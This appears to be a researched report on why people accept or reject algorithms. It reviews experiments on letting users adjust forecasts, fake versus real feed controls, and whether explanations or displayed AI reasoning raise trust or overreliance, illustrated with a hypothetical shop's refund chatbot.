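- **Expectations and expertise:** people expect too much of an algorithm, or lack the training to use it well.
- **Decision autonomy:** people feel that they have too little control over the decision.
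- **Incentives:** people have no good reason to use the algorithm, or have reasons not to.
- **Cognitive compatibility:** the algorithm doesn't fit the way people think through a problem.
- **Divergent rationalities:** people and algorithms differ over what makes a good decision, for instance when a person uses a rule of thumb in an uncertain situation and the algorithm calculates an optimum.

Perceived control belongs under decision autonomy. Visibility has no group of its own but is closest to cognitive compatibility, since people struggle to fit a tool into their thinking without some idea of how it works. The review is about why people reject algorithms, which they can do without being frustrated, and its list of causes is unranked.

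*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) directly compared the effects of control and results. It built on three earlier experiments by the same Dutch group, in which 1,192 people in Britain imagined that either an algorithm or a human expert was investing their money or choosing them a date. Each person read about one adviser. The predicted return on the investment was either 2% or 20%, and the predicted match with the date was either 57% or 92%. The adviser either made the decision automatically or gave advice that the person could refuse. Participants rated their acceptance of the decision from 1 to 7.

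In the newer experiments, people saw an algorithm and a human expert side by side and rated which they would choose, from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The predicted returns were 3% or 21%, and the accuracy of the match was 75% or 95%. One experiment gave participants £1 to invest. The abstract reports 841 participants, but the samples in the three experiments add up to 631.

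The table shows how many points control and better predicted results added to the average rating. For the side-by-side choices, it shows the effect of what the algorithm offered.

| Decision | How people judged it | Added by control | Added by better results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | One adviser | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Investment, repeated | One adviser | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Dating | One adviser | 0.94 | 1.14 |
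| Investment | Side by side | 0.50 | 2.40 |
| Investment with £1 | Side by side | No reliable effect | 2.04 |
| Dating | Side by side | 1.70 | 1.30 |

People who judged a single adviser cared about control in every case, and for investments control mattered slightly more than a higher return. When people compared advisers side by side, the higher return mattered far more than control. A return of 21% may look much better next to one of 3% than it does alone, because someone who sees only one figure has less to judge it by.

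The results for dating changed in the opposite direction. Control mattered less than a better match when people judged one adviser, but more when they compared two. The difference in match quality was also smaller in the two-adviser comparison, at 20 percentage points instead of 35. How much people seem to value control therefore depends partly on how much they would have to give up for it, so no single experiment can settle whether control or quality matters more in general.

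The small stakes in the experiment with real money weaken its evidence that people will give up control for better results. The two predicted returns on £1 differed by only 18 pence, and people who gave up control lost a say over only £1. A shop manager choosing a chatbot that could drive away customers has more reason to keep the final say.

Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference. In the earlier series, it reliably affected only two of six measures, and both effects were small. In the later series, people slightly preferred the human for dating advice but had no clear preference for investment advice. When only the dating algorithm gave them the final say, they preferred it, with an average rating of 5.55. When only the human did, the average was 2.22. Much of what looks like dislike of AI may therefore be dislike of losing control or of getting a worse result.

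None of these experiments shows that people value control for its own sake. The results were only predictions, so having the final say also let people refuse a bad investment. The final say is even more clearly useful in dating, because a person may not want to meet a 95% match. The experiments also measured acceptance and preference, which are closer to adoption than to frustration, and in all but one, people only imagined the decision. To isolate the value of control itself, researchers could guarantee the same result with and without it, then test whether people still wanted it and how much they would pay for it.

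### How to tell the explanations apart

The shop could test several of these explanations by asking its clerks how frustrated they were after each batch of replies. It could give two groups the same accurate drafts but give only one group an undo button, which hardly anyone would need. If the group with the button is less frustrated, blocked goals can't explain the difference, because both groups finished the same work. The noise experiments suggest that the button would reduce frustration.

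To test for reactance, the shop could let half the clerks edit drafts for a week and then remove the option, while the other half never have it. Everyone has the same tool in the second week, so extra frustration among those who lost the option would suggest that the loss caused it. The shop could also warn some of them in advance, which would reduce surprise without restoring the freedom to edit. If the warning greatly reduced frustration, surprise was probably a large part of the problem.

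The manager could easily vary responsibility without changing the chatbot by signing half the emails himself and taking any complaints about them. If clerks found the same errors less frustrating in those emails, part of their frustration came from being held responsible for the tool's errors.

When the tool makes mistakes, it is harder to separate the effects of blocked goals and missing control on frustration, because a clerk who can correct a draft also gets her work done. One solution is to let half the clerks correct their own drafts and have a colleague correct the drafts for the other half, equally quickly and well. Every customer then gets the right refund date on time, but only half the clerks control the answer.

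## Are people more willing to use an AI whose answers they can change?

People are usually more willing to use an AI whose answers they can change, at least in forecasting experiments. In the best-known series of experiments, letting people alter a statistical model's forecasts raised the share who chose the model by 21 to 44 percentage points, and allowing only tiny changes worked almost as well as allowing larger ones. Most later studies also found an increase, though in some it was much smaller. People's changes can make the answers worse, though, and even a setting that does nothing may please them slightly. These experiments mainly measured whether people chose a tool. Some also asked about satisfaction, which is a closer but imperfect measure of frustration.

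### A small say over the forecast

The experiments that gave algorithm aversion its name let people rely on the model either completely or not at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested partial reliance. In their Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a standardised maths test. They had nine facts about each student, such as the student's favourite subject, and learned that a statistical model using the same facts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

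Before starting, three groups chose between using their own forecasts and the model's. In the group that could not alter the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% in the group that could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% in the group that could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely. A fourth group didn't have to choose. They saw all the model's forecasts and used them as they liked, and their own forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average. People in the first group made their forecasts without seeing the model's, and differed from it by 18.7 percentiles. Seeing a forecast before forming their own view seems to draw people towards it.

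Study 1 is the same in the published article and the earlier working paper, but the numbering differs after that. The working paper has four studies, while the article has three and includes an experiment on airline passengers in its supplement.

| Task and participants | Where it appears | Chose a fixed model | Chose a model they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people in a laboratory | Study 1 in both versions | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
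| US states ranked by airline passengers, 1,040 people online | Working paper, Study 2 | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks), 77% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Test scores, 816 people online | Article, Study 2 (working paper, Study 3) | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |

In the last row, reducing how far people could adjust the model's forecasts from 10 percentiles to 2 did not reliably change how many chose to use the model. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control.

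The researchers started from the idea that people reject a model because they know it will make mistakes they can't fix. But people who can change a forecast by at most 2 percentiles can't fix much. If the model puts a student at the 60th percentile and the right answer is the 40th, they can only lower the forecast to the 58th. In that study, such small changes could raise or lower someone's bonus by ten cents at most, and people moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. The wish to fix errors therefore can't fully explain the result, unless people greatly overestimated what a small change could do.

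The wording of the choice may have contributed to the gap. Every participant had to type out the rule for their group, and people with the fixed model typed that they "will not be able to change the model's estimates". Some might not have minded the restriction if they hadn't just typed it out. Users of most real tools don't see such a statement, so the gap could be smaller outside the laboratory.

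People are also more willing to use another person's forecasts when they can change them. In a further experiment with 2,014 people, some could choose to use an earlier participant's forecasts, while others could choose the model's. Letting people adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose the model's from 46% to 69%. A clerk who wants to edit a chatbot's drafts may also want to edit a colleague's.

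### What people think after using the model

Choosing an untried tool is easier than continuing to use one that has made mistakes. The article's Study 3 (Study 4 in the working paper) therefore followed 818 people through two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, they could not choose their method. Half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely.

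Before they learned their results, people who had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged were less satisfied with their method than people who could adjust them. People who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could adjust them without limit. Accuracy did not justify the first group's lower satisfaction, since the unaltered forecasts were at least as accurate as the adjusted ones. Differences in confidence between the groups were too small to be reliable.

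Then everyone saw how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for the second round. Most people (51–74%, depending on the group) chose to combine the model's forecasts with their own judgement. But having been able to make changes made people more willing to use the model alone, with 30% choosing to do so, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to make changes.

This may be because people who adjusted forecasts had felt how hard the task was, while the others had only seen the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that the second group never received feedback on forecasts of their own, which may have left them overconfident. If so, a returns clerk who edits a chatbot's drafts for a week might become more willing to send them unedited, because she learns how seldom her edits improve them. She could also learn that the drafts are bad. Participants in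 this experiment didn't have that experience with the model because it forecast better than most people.

The working paper also reports that control made people more tolerant of error. Dietvorst and colleagues compared ratings from before and after people learned their results, and only those who could not change the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident. The published article leaves this out of its main text because people had read about two other methods before giving the second set of ratings. Those who could not change the forecasts may have lowered their ratings because the other methods sounded better, rather than because of the errors. The evidence that control increases satisfaction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people forgive mistakes.

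### When changes make the answers worse

People often make a good model's forecasts less accurate when they adjust them. An organisation might still gain, if enough people use the model who would otherwise have ignored it. The average error across a group is:

average error = (share using the model × their error) + (share not using it × their error)

Study 1 supplies the shares, which are 32% for the fixed model and 76% for the one that people could adjust by 10 percentiles. The working paper's Study 4 supplies the errors in its second round. People who used their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, those who used the model alone by 18.2, and those who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles by 17.9. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance. Putting these together gives:

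- **Fixed model:** (0.32 × 18.2) + (0.68 × 24.5) = 22.5
- **Adjustable model:** (0.76 × 17.9) + (0.24 × 24.5) = 19.5

The option to adjust cuts the average error by about 3 percentiles, almost entirely because more people use the model. The error among people who adjust could rise from 17.9 to about 21.8 percentiles before the gain vanished. People who could change the forecasts freely had an error of 20.25 percentiles in the second round. If 76% of a group had that error, the group's average would be 21.3, still below the 22.5 average without the option to adjust.

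This is only an illustration, because it mixes laboratory and online participants and assumes that people who refuse a fixed model would forecast as badly as those who preferred their own judgement in the later study. An employer who could make everyone use the unaltered model would do better still, with an average error of 18.2. But the experiment suggests that people would be less satisfied, and an employer can't always tell whether staff follow the model.

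In the working paper's experiment with airline passenger forecasts, letting people overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%. But the group's forecasts were about as inaccurate as those of people offered a model they could not change. Those who chose the model moved the forecasts they could change by 4.2 ranks on average. People limited to changes of 5 ranks moved the forecasts by only 1.8, and their group was somewhat more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that it may be safer to limit the size of each change than the number of changes.

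Accuracy also fell in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), an experiment that used the same student forecasts with 292 people in Switzerland. This time, participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and another person's, which the researchers had selected to be almost identical. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the forecast they received, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But the average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

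The increase in error is small, and under this design nothing could offset it. Both sources were equally accurate, so choosing the algorithm more often could not improve the results, and only people's changes could affect them. In the earlier studies, people who rejected the model used their own forecasts, which were much worse. Whether control improves results therefore depends on what people would do without the tool, as well as on how well they correct it.

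Sele and Chugunova also found that people were no more likely to change the worst forecasts, although catching the worst mistakes is a common reason for having a person review an AI's decisions. People changed 60% of the forecasts that missed by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did change a forecast, they moved the badly wrong ones less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). They had the same nine facts as the algorithm, so a student with an unusual result may have looked ordinary to them. Professionals who know something that a model doesn't can do better at catching its mistakes.

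Being able to adjust the forecasts also made people more confident in their own predictions. Those who could rated their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not, although their predictions were slightly worse. Even so, most participants wanted a person to almost always monitor important decisions made by algorithms.

A limit on the size of changes suits a model whose forecasts are roughly right, but it would not help with the kitchen shop's chatbot, which gives an outdated figure of 60 days. A clerk allowed to change that number by up to 10 could only lower it to 50, which is still wrong. If the shop wants to limit clerks' edits, it could let them correct any fact as long as they link the page that supports the correction.

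### Changing the answer or changing how the tool works

The clerk who edits a draft has outcome control, the ability to change or overrule a tool's answer. Process control is the ability to influence how the tool is built or what information it uses, as the manager does by choosing which help pages the chatbot searches. It appeals to organisations because it gives people influence without changing individual answers, so they have fewer chances to make a good answer worse.

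In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of influencing a computer's forecasts. At Ostfalia University in Germany, 157 students first chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the computer's, then each forecast a share price ten times from four known influences. Of the students who could not influence the computer, 44% chose it. The share was 69% among those who could change each of its forecasts by up to €5, on an average share price of €100. It was 58% among those who could decide once, at the start, how much weight the computer gave to the mood of the market, one of the four influences.

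The first result closely matches the American studies, but the second is harder to interpret. The rise from 44% to 58% was not statistically significant, and Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say over the result. However, each group had only 52 or 53 students, and the gap between 58% and 69% could also be due to chance. The students knew that market mood mattered less than the other three influences, so they may reasonably not have cared much about having a say over it.

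Neither kind of control made the forecasts much less accurate. The computer alone missed by €13.40 on average, students who adjusted its forecasts missed by €13.52, and students who set the weight missed by €13.30. Students who relied on their own forecasts missed by €18.28. Across the whole group, including those who rejected the computer, both kinds of control lowered the average error by about €1.

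Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested two forms of process control with online participants. People were more willing to use a model when they could choose the algorithm used to train it. As in the German result, letting them change the information the model used had no such effect. People who had both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one. This fits the finding that 2 percentiles of freedom worked about as well as 10, since in both cases extra control added little or nothing.

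It isn't clear why choosing an algorithm should help when choosing inputs does not. People may see the algorithm as the main part of the tool and a single input as a detail, even if the input affects the answers more. If so, perceived control would matter more than actual influence.

Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the benefit of outcome control and had trouble getting consistent results. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people take part in studies for pay. An earlier version of the work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, discusses the difficulty of replicating such experiments on these sites. A person who does dozens of these tasks a week might choose whichever option is quickest. Other studies support the effect, including *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*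 (2025), which also varied how much of the model people could see. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

These participants had process control over a tool they would use for a few minutes. Operators may value that control more because they live with the consequences for months. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites research in which letting people choose a forecasting model and its settings increased their satisfaction and led them to make fewer changes to its forecasts later. According to the paper, people don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. At the shop, a manager who helps choose the chatbot's sources might complain less and also remove the old refund page.

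### Does the control have to work?

If 2 percentiles of control are almost as attractive as 10, a company might wonder whether it needs to give people any real control. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that researchers could try giving users only an illusion of control, which would leave the algorithm's forecasts unchanged.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) had already tested something similar with social media, where software decides which posts people see. They gave people a slider that was supposed to make a Twitter feed show more popular or less popular posts. For some people it worked, and for others it shuffled the posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether or not it worked, and the fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

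When the feed didn't do what people expected, they often blamed themselves. Some found reasons why a post that seemed wrong did fit the setting. This makes complaints a less reliable way to judge a tool. For example, a customer who rewords her question to a refund chatbot five times may decide that she is bad at asking questions and never complain to the shop.

A newer and larger experiment found much less benefit. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), 762 US adults browsed a Twitter feed for one minute with a working popularity slider, a fake one, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no setting. The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. To check whether changing the method had removed the effect, Hsu and colleagues recruited 123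 regular Twitter users for further experiments that copied the 2018 study more closely, but the effect was still small.

One reason is that most people left the settings alone. Only 28% of those with the fake slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control, which made them slightly more satisfied. The researchers estimate that using the fake slider raised a person's chance of rating their control highly from 8% to 12%. People who had a slider but never used it were no more satisfied than people without one.

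That last result may not contradict the noise experiment by Glass and Singer, in which a stop button protected people who never pressed it. Those participants faced something unpleasant and knew exactly how to end it. People who saw a slider beside a minute of harmless posts had nothing unpleasant to stop, and some may not have noticed the slider. An AI agent that is about to delete files is more like the noise, so a stop button could still reassure people who never use it, though none of the feed experiments tested this.

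People also seem to be fairly good at telling when a choice makes no difference. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, who chose between options that were in practice identical, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Choosing rarely made them feel more likely to get the result they wanted, unless it really did improve their chances. A fake setting may therefore work only while people have some reason to believe in it and can't easily check it. For example, it is harder to tell whether a feed contains more popular posts than it otherwise would than to see whether the chatbot still says 60 days.

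Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tried different designs for TikTok's feed and found that even small changes could support users' sense of agency. Participants most liked the design that split the feed into pages, although its measured effects were subtle. They also found some tension between how well a design worked and how intrusive it seemed.

### What happens when people notice

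YouTube's feedback buttons show how people behave when they come to doubt a control they have used for years. In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) studied these buttons for Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. In a randomised experiment, they counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to ones people had rejected. The table shows how many unwanted recommendations each option prevented.

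| YouTube's feedback option | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

All of the buttons did something, but even the best one let through more than half of what people had tried to stop. After one person removed a medical video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, YouTube kept suggesting similar titles for the next three months. YouTube rejected the criticism, saying the method ignored how the controls actually work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, an article about the report. A button for blocking one channel needn't block similar videos from other channels, but the people who press it may not know that. If the label leads them to expect more than the button does, they will be disappointed even if it works as its designers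 intended.

Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people, and many had noticed. They pressed various buttons to see what would help, and some turned to privacy tools or changed how they watched videos. One participant complained that the algorithm "seems incapable of remembering a lesson for very long". These comments come closer to describing frustration than anything in the forecasting experiments. But volunteers for a project about bad recommendations were probably more annoyed than the average viewer, and the survey can't show whether they would have been happier without any buttons.

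A useless control could be worse than none for two reasons. People waste effort on it, and they may keep trying for some time if they blame themselves when it doesn't work. It also raises expectations. According to Brehm's theory of reactance, people resist losing a freedom they thought they had, so a person who finds out that a slider is fake may feel the loss of control more strongly than someone who never had a slider. The feed experiments measured satisfaction soon after people had used the setting, so they provide little evidence of how people would feel a month later, or after reading that it never worked.

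### Is it honest to offer a token amount of control?

The 2-percentile limit and the fake slider both give people very little control, but only the slider is deceptive. Participants in the forecasting study had to type out a set sentence stating the limit before they chose, and 68% still chose the model, apparently because they found even that little control worth having. A shop that tells its clerks "you can edit the greeting but not the policy" is also giving them limited control and being open about the limit.

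Hsu and colleagues argue that fake controls on social media are rarely ethical. People use a feed for many purposes, including news, so a setting that misrepresents what they see can also mislead them about the world. Hsu and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a platform that quietly ignores requests for more dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder, if that person would later approve. They also point to the legal risk. Facebook once offered a setting that appeared to limit data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with apps that those friends used, and a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

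The practical case for deception is also weak, because real control hardly reduces accuracy when a company limits the changes people can make. In the worked example, if a fake control attracted the same 76% of people and left the model's forecasts unchanged, the average error would be (0.76 × 18.2) + (0.24 × 24.5) = 19.7 percentiles, compared with 19.5 for the real control. At Ostfalia, students' changes added only 12 cents to the average error.

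Some cases are less clear, because a control can be real and disclosed but still serve mainly to win people over. An employer might let staff move the shifts a scheduling algorithm assigns by ten minutes so that they stop objecting to them. The experiments suggest that many would feel better about the system, but the change wouldn't help someone who can't work on Tuesdays. In the forecasting studies, participants earned more money by accepting the model. Where a tool's decisions are bad for the people it affects, a small concession that makes them accept those decisions could leave them worse off.

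A thumbs-down button in the refund chatbot's window gives the customer a little influence over what the next customer will read if a clerk reads the ratings every Friday and passes on the errors. If nobody reads the ratings, the customer has no influence, and the shop could remove the button or start reading the ratings. The shop could also label the button more exactly, for instance "Tell us this was wrong. We can't change your answer, but we check these every week", and add a link to a person who can change the answer.

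## Does showing people how an AI works make them trust it?

Across 90 studies, people tended to report slightly more trust in AI systems that were easier to understand. But people also trust explanations that contain no useful information, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In several experiments, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its mistakes. Researchers usually show people more of how a system works without giving them more control over it, and they measure stated trust or reliance but seldom frustration.

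### The case for explaining

People may reject a good tool because they can't see how it arrives at its advice. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared how well computers and people predict which jokes someone will find funny, a task where humans should have an edge. The study used 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*. The computer predicted better than strangers, friends or family did, yet people were reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought they understood how a person picks a joke for someone but not how a computer does. If not understanding a tool puts people off, explaining it should make them more willing to use it.

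In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies, mainly of AI that does not generate text, chosen from 1,305 search results published between 2017 and 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Atf and Lewis call this "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their analysis. Correlations under 0.3 are usually called weak.

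Differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust (the correlation squared is 0.038). If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who finds an AI more explainable than average has about a 56% chance of also trusting it more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Results also vary between studies by more than chance would produce. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis estimate, the true correlation ranges from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the tool, the explanation and the people.

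A correlation between clear explanations and trust doesn't show that the explanations cause the trust. People who already like a tool may rate its explanations as clearer, and a tool that works well may get high ratings for both clarity and trust. The correlation also doesn't show whether people acted on their trust, or whether that trust was justified.

People's trust in a tool can depend more on who made it than on how well they understand it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents helped build an online tool that showed them their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it hardly changed whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had made it.

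### A lower grade than expected

Explanations may matter most to people who have just had a bad result. Kizilcec (2016, *How Much Information?*) got this idea from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students with harsh graders were upset. They calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the corrected grades. Their reaction is closer to frustration than most of what researchers in this field measure, but it is one anecdote.

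Kizilcec then ran an experiment with 103 people in an online course who graded one another's essays. Software adjusted each grade to correct for harsh and careless graders. One group saw only their final grade. Another also read a paragraph on how and why the software adjusted it, and a third saw the paragraph plus the original grades. Everyone then rated how well they understood the grading and how fair, accurate and trustworthy it was, and Kizilcec averaged the four ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. The learners had also graded their own essays, so he could tell who had expected a better grade.

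| What learners saw | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade alone | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the software adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of that and the original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system most when they read about the procedure but did not see the original grades. The other learners' trust did not depend reliably on what they saw. The amount of information made no reliable difference to average trust across all learners, so a company that looked only at the average across its users could easily conclude that an explanation had no effect.

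The original grades may have confused people, since learners who saw them rated their understanding of the system lower than those who saw only the paragraph. The grades may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. But with 103 people split into six groups, each average comes from very few learners. The paragraph also told learners that the software corrected for harsh graders, so some of the benefit may have come from reassurance rather than from knowing how the system worked.

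The customer with the coffee grinder is in much the same position as a disappointed learner. A sentence about when and why the shop changed its return period might help her accept the refusal, but seeing every page the chatbot searched would mostly show her that one of them listed a 60-day return period.

### Explanations with nothing in them

In a well-known psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library copy machine for permission to go ahead of them. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copy machine.

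In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested explanations in a meal-planning app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read how the app used her age, weight and height to calculate calories, and how certain each recommendation was.

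The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people in the group without explanations chose it, and all of them cited the mother's tastes. Four people chose it in each of the other two groups. The four who received empty explanations said they wanted the best result for her and gave more weight to the algorithm's recommendation than to her preferences.

On most questions about trust, the typical answer was also higher in both groups that had explanations. Real explanations may still have increased trust more than empty ones. Six of the ten people with real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with three with empty explanations and none with no explanation. The groups are too small to be sure of any of this, since a split as uneven as four against none would occur by chance in about 9% of such comparisons. Everyone in the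 study also had a background in IT.

Still, the result exposes a weakness in many other experiments. Researchers who compare an explanation only with no explanation can't tell whether people responded to its content or its mere presence. Eiband and colleagues suggest using empty explanations as a comparison. *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, did this with 37 adolescents on a mathematics website and found that explanations could raise their initial trust.

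A company could also use empty explanations to gain trust without earning it. The shop could have its chatbot add "based on our current policies" to every answer, and customers might well find the 60-day figure more believable.

### When an explanation makes mistakes harder to catch

More trust helps people only if the answers they trust are right. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. As a made-up example, suppose 90 of the chatbot's 100 daily drafts are right, and the returns clerk looks up the rule whenever she doubts one. At first she accepts 80% of the right drafts and 50% of the wrong ones. After the shop adds a fluent explanation to each draft, she accepts 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones.

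With the explanations, she looks up 12 drafts a day instead of 23, which saves her 11 minutes if each takes a minute. But she also sends out seven wrong answers instead of five. If each wrong answer leads to half an hour of complaints, the two extra ones take up an hour of the shop's time, though a survey would show only that she trusts the chatbot more.

In experiments, explanations have made people agree more with an AI's recommendations, whether or not the AI was right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Gagan Bansal and others that found this, and a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others that found the same for language models answering general knowledge questions.

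People can also miss a mistake simply because they have too much to look at. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats, mostly with a model's help. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. The short version of the formula was:

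price = ($350,000 × bathrooms) + ($1,000 × square feet) + a constant

A longer version used eight facts about each flat. People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula, even though copying the model would have made them more accurate. In the first experiment they reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment showed no reliable increase.

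The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far more than they are worth to someone with one bedroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. The exception was the third experiment, in which people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model.

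Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the flat's odd layout because they were busy with the numbers in the formula. In the fourth experiment, they therefore warned some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a reliable difference.

The warning is an easy remedy, but someone has to know which cases are unusual. The researchers suggest training a second model to find them. That would not help the kitchen shop, because questions about the return period are among the most ordinary its chatbot receives.

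### What chatbots show of their reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate text before they answer, and companies present it to users as the model's "thinking" or "reasoning". DeepSeek's R1 model makes the full text available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show a summary, according to Palod and colleagues. In a small survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users, whom the researchers had chosen for their experience, said they reviewed such text sometimes or often.

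This text may not show how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models could answer correctly even when the text made no sense to a reader.

Sometimes the displayed text only states what the chatbot aims to do, without showing any reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested such messages with 234 people who asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. For five seconds before the advice, one group saw a "thinking" message that promised expert, evidence-based guidance, and another saw one that promised empathy. A third group saw no message. The chatbot's instructions for writing the advice were the same for all three groups.

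On a 100-point scale of "understanding and trust", the chatbot scored 71.6 with the message promising expertise, 65.4 with the message promising empathy and 61.7 with no message. The score for empathy was not reliably different from the score for no message. Only one of the scale's four items is about trust, and the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The messages made no reliable difference to how competent people thought the chatbot was or whether they wanted to use it again.

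The promise of expertise works much like the meal app's empty explanations, since it gives no information about where the advice comes from. A promise like this can also backfire. Some people who were promised empathy were disappointed by the neutral advice that followed, and one felt "irritated because it took too long".

### Does the reasoning help people catch mistakes?

Showing an AI's real reasoning could help in a way that a promise can't, because readers might notice errors in it. Those errors should be easiest to notice for people who know something the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people screen candidates with an AI's help. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a personality rating,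 which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

Each participant made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some saw none of the AI's reasoning, some saw a short version and others saw a long one.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when both had the same facts | Agreed when the person knew more | Gain in accuracy from knowing more |
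|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Short reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Long reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

When people knew more than the AI, seeing its reasoning led them to agree with it in about one more of every 25 decisions. The length of the reasoning did not affect how often they agreed. People used what they knew, but their knowledge helped them less when they had read the AI's reasoning.

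Part of that smaller gain may come from a higher starting point rather than overreliance. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made people modestly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, when the AI was usually the better judge. That left them less room to improve. The extra agreement in the second half is therefore stronger evidence of overreliance than the smaller gain is.

Palod and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which people know too little to check the answer. They gave five groups of about 25 people who had finished high school eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

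| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

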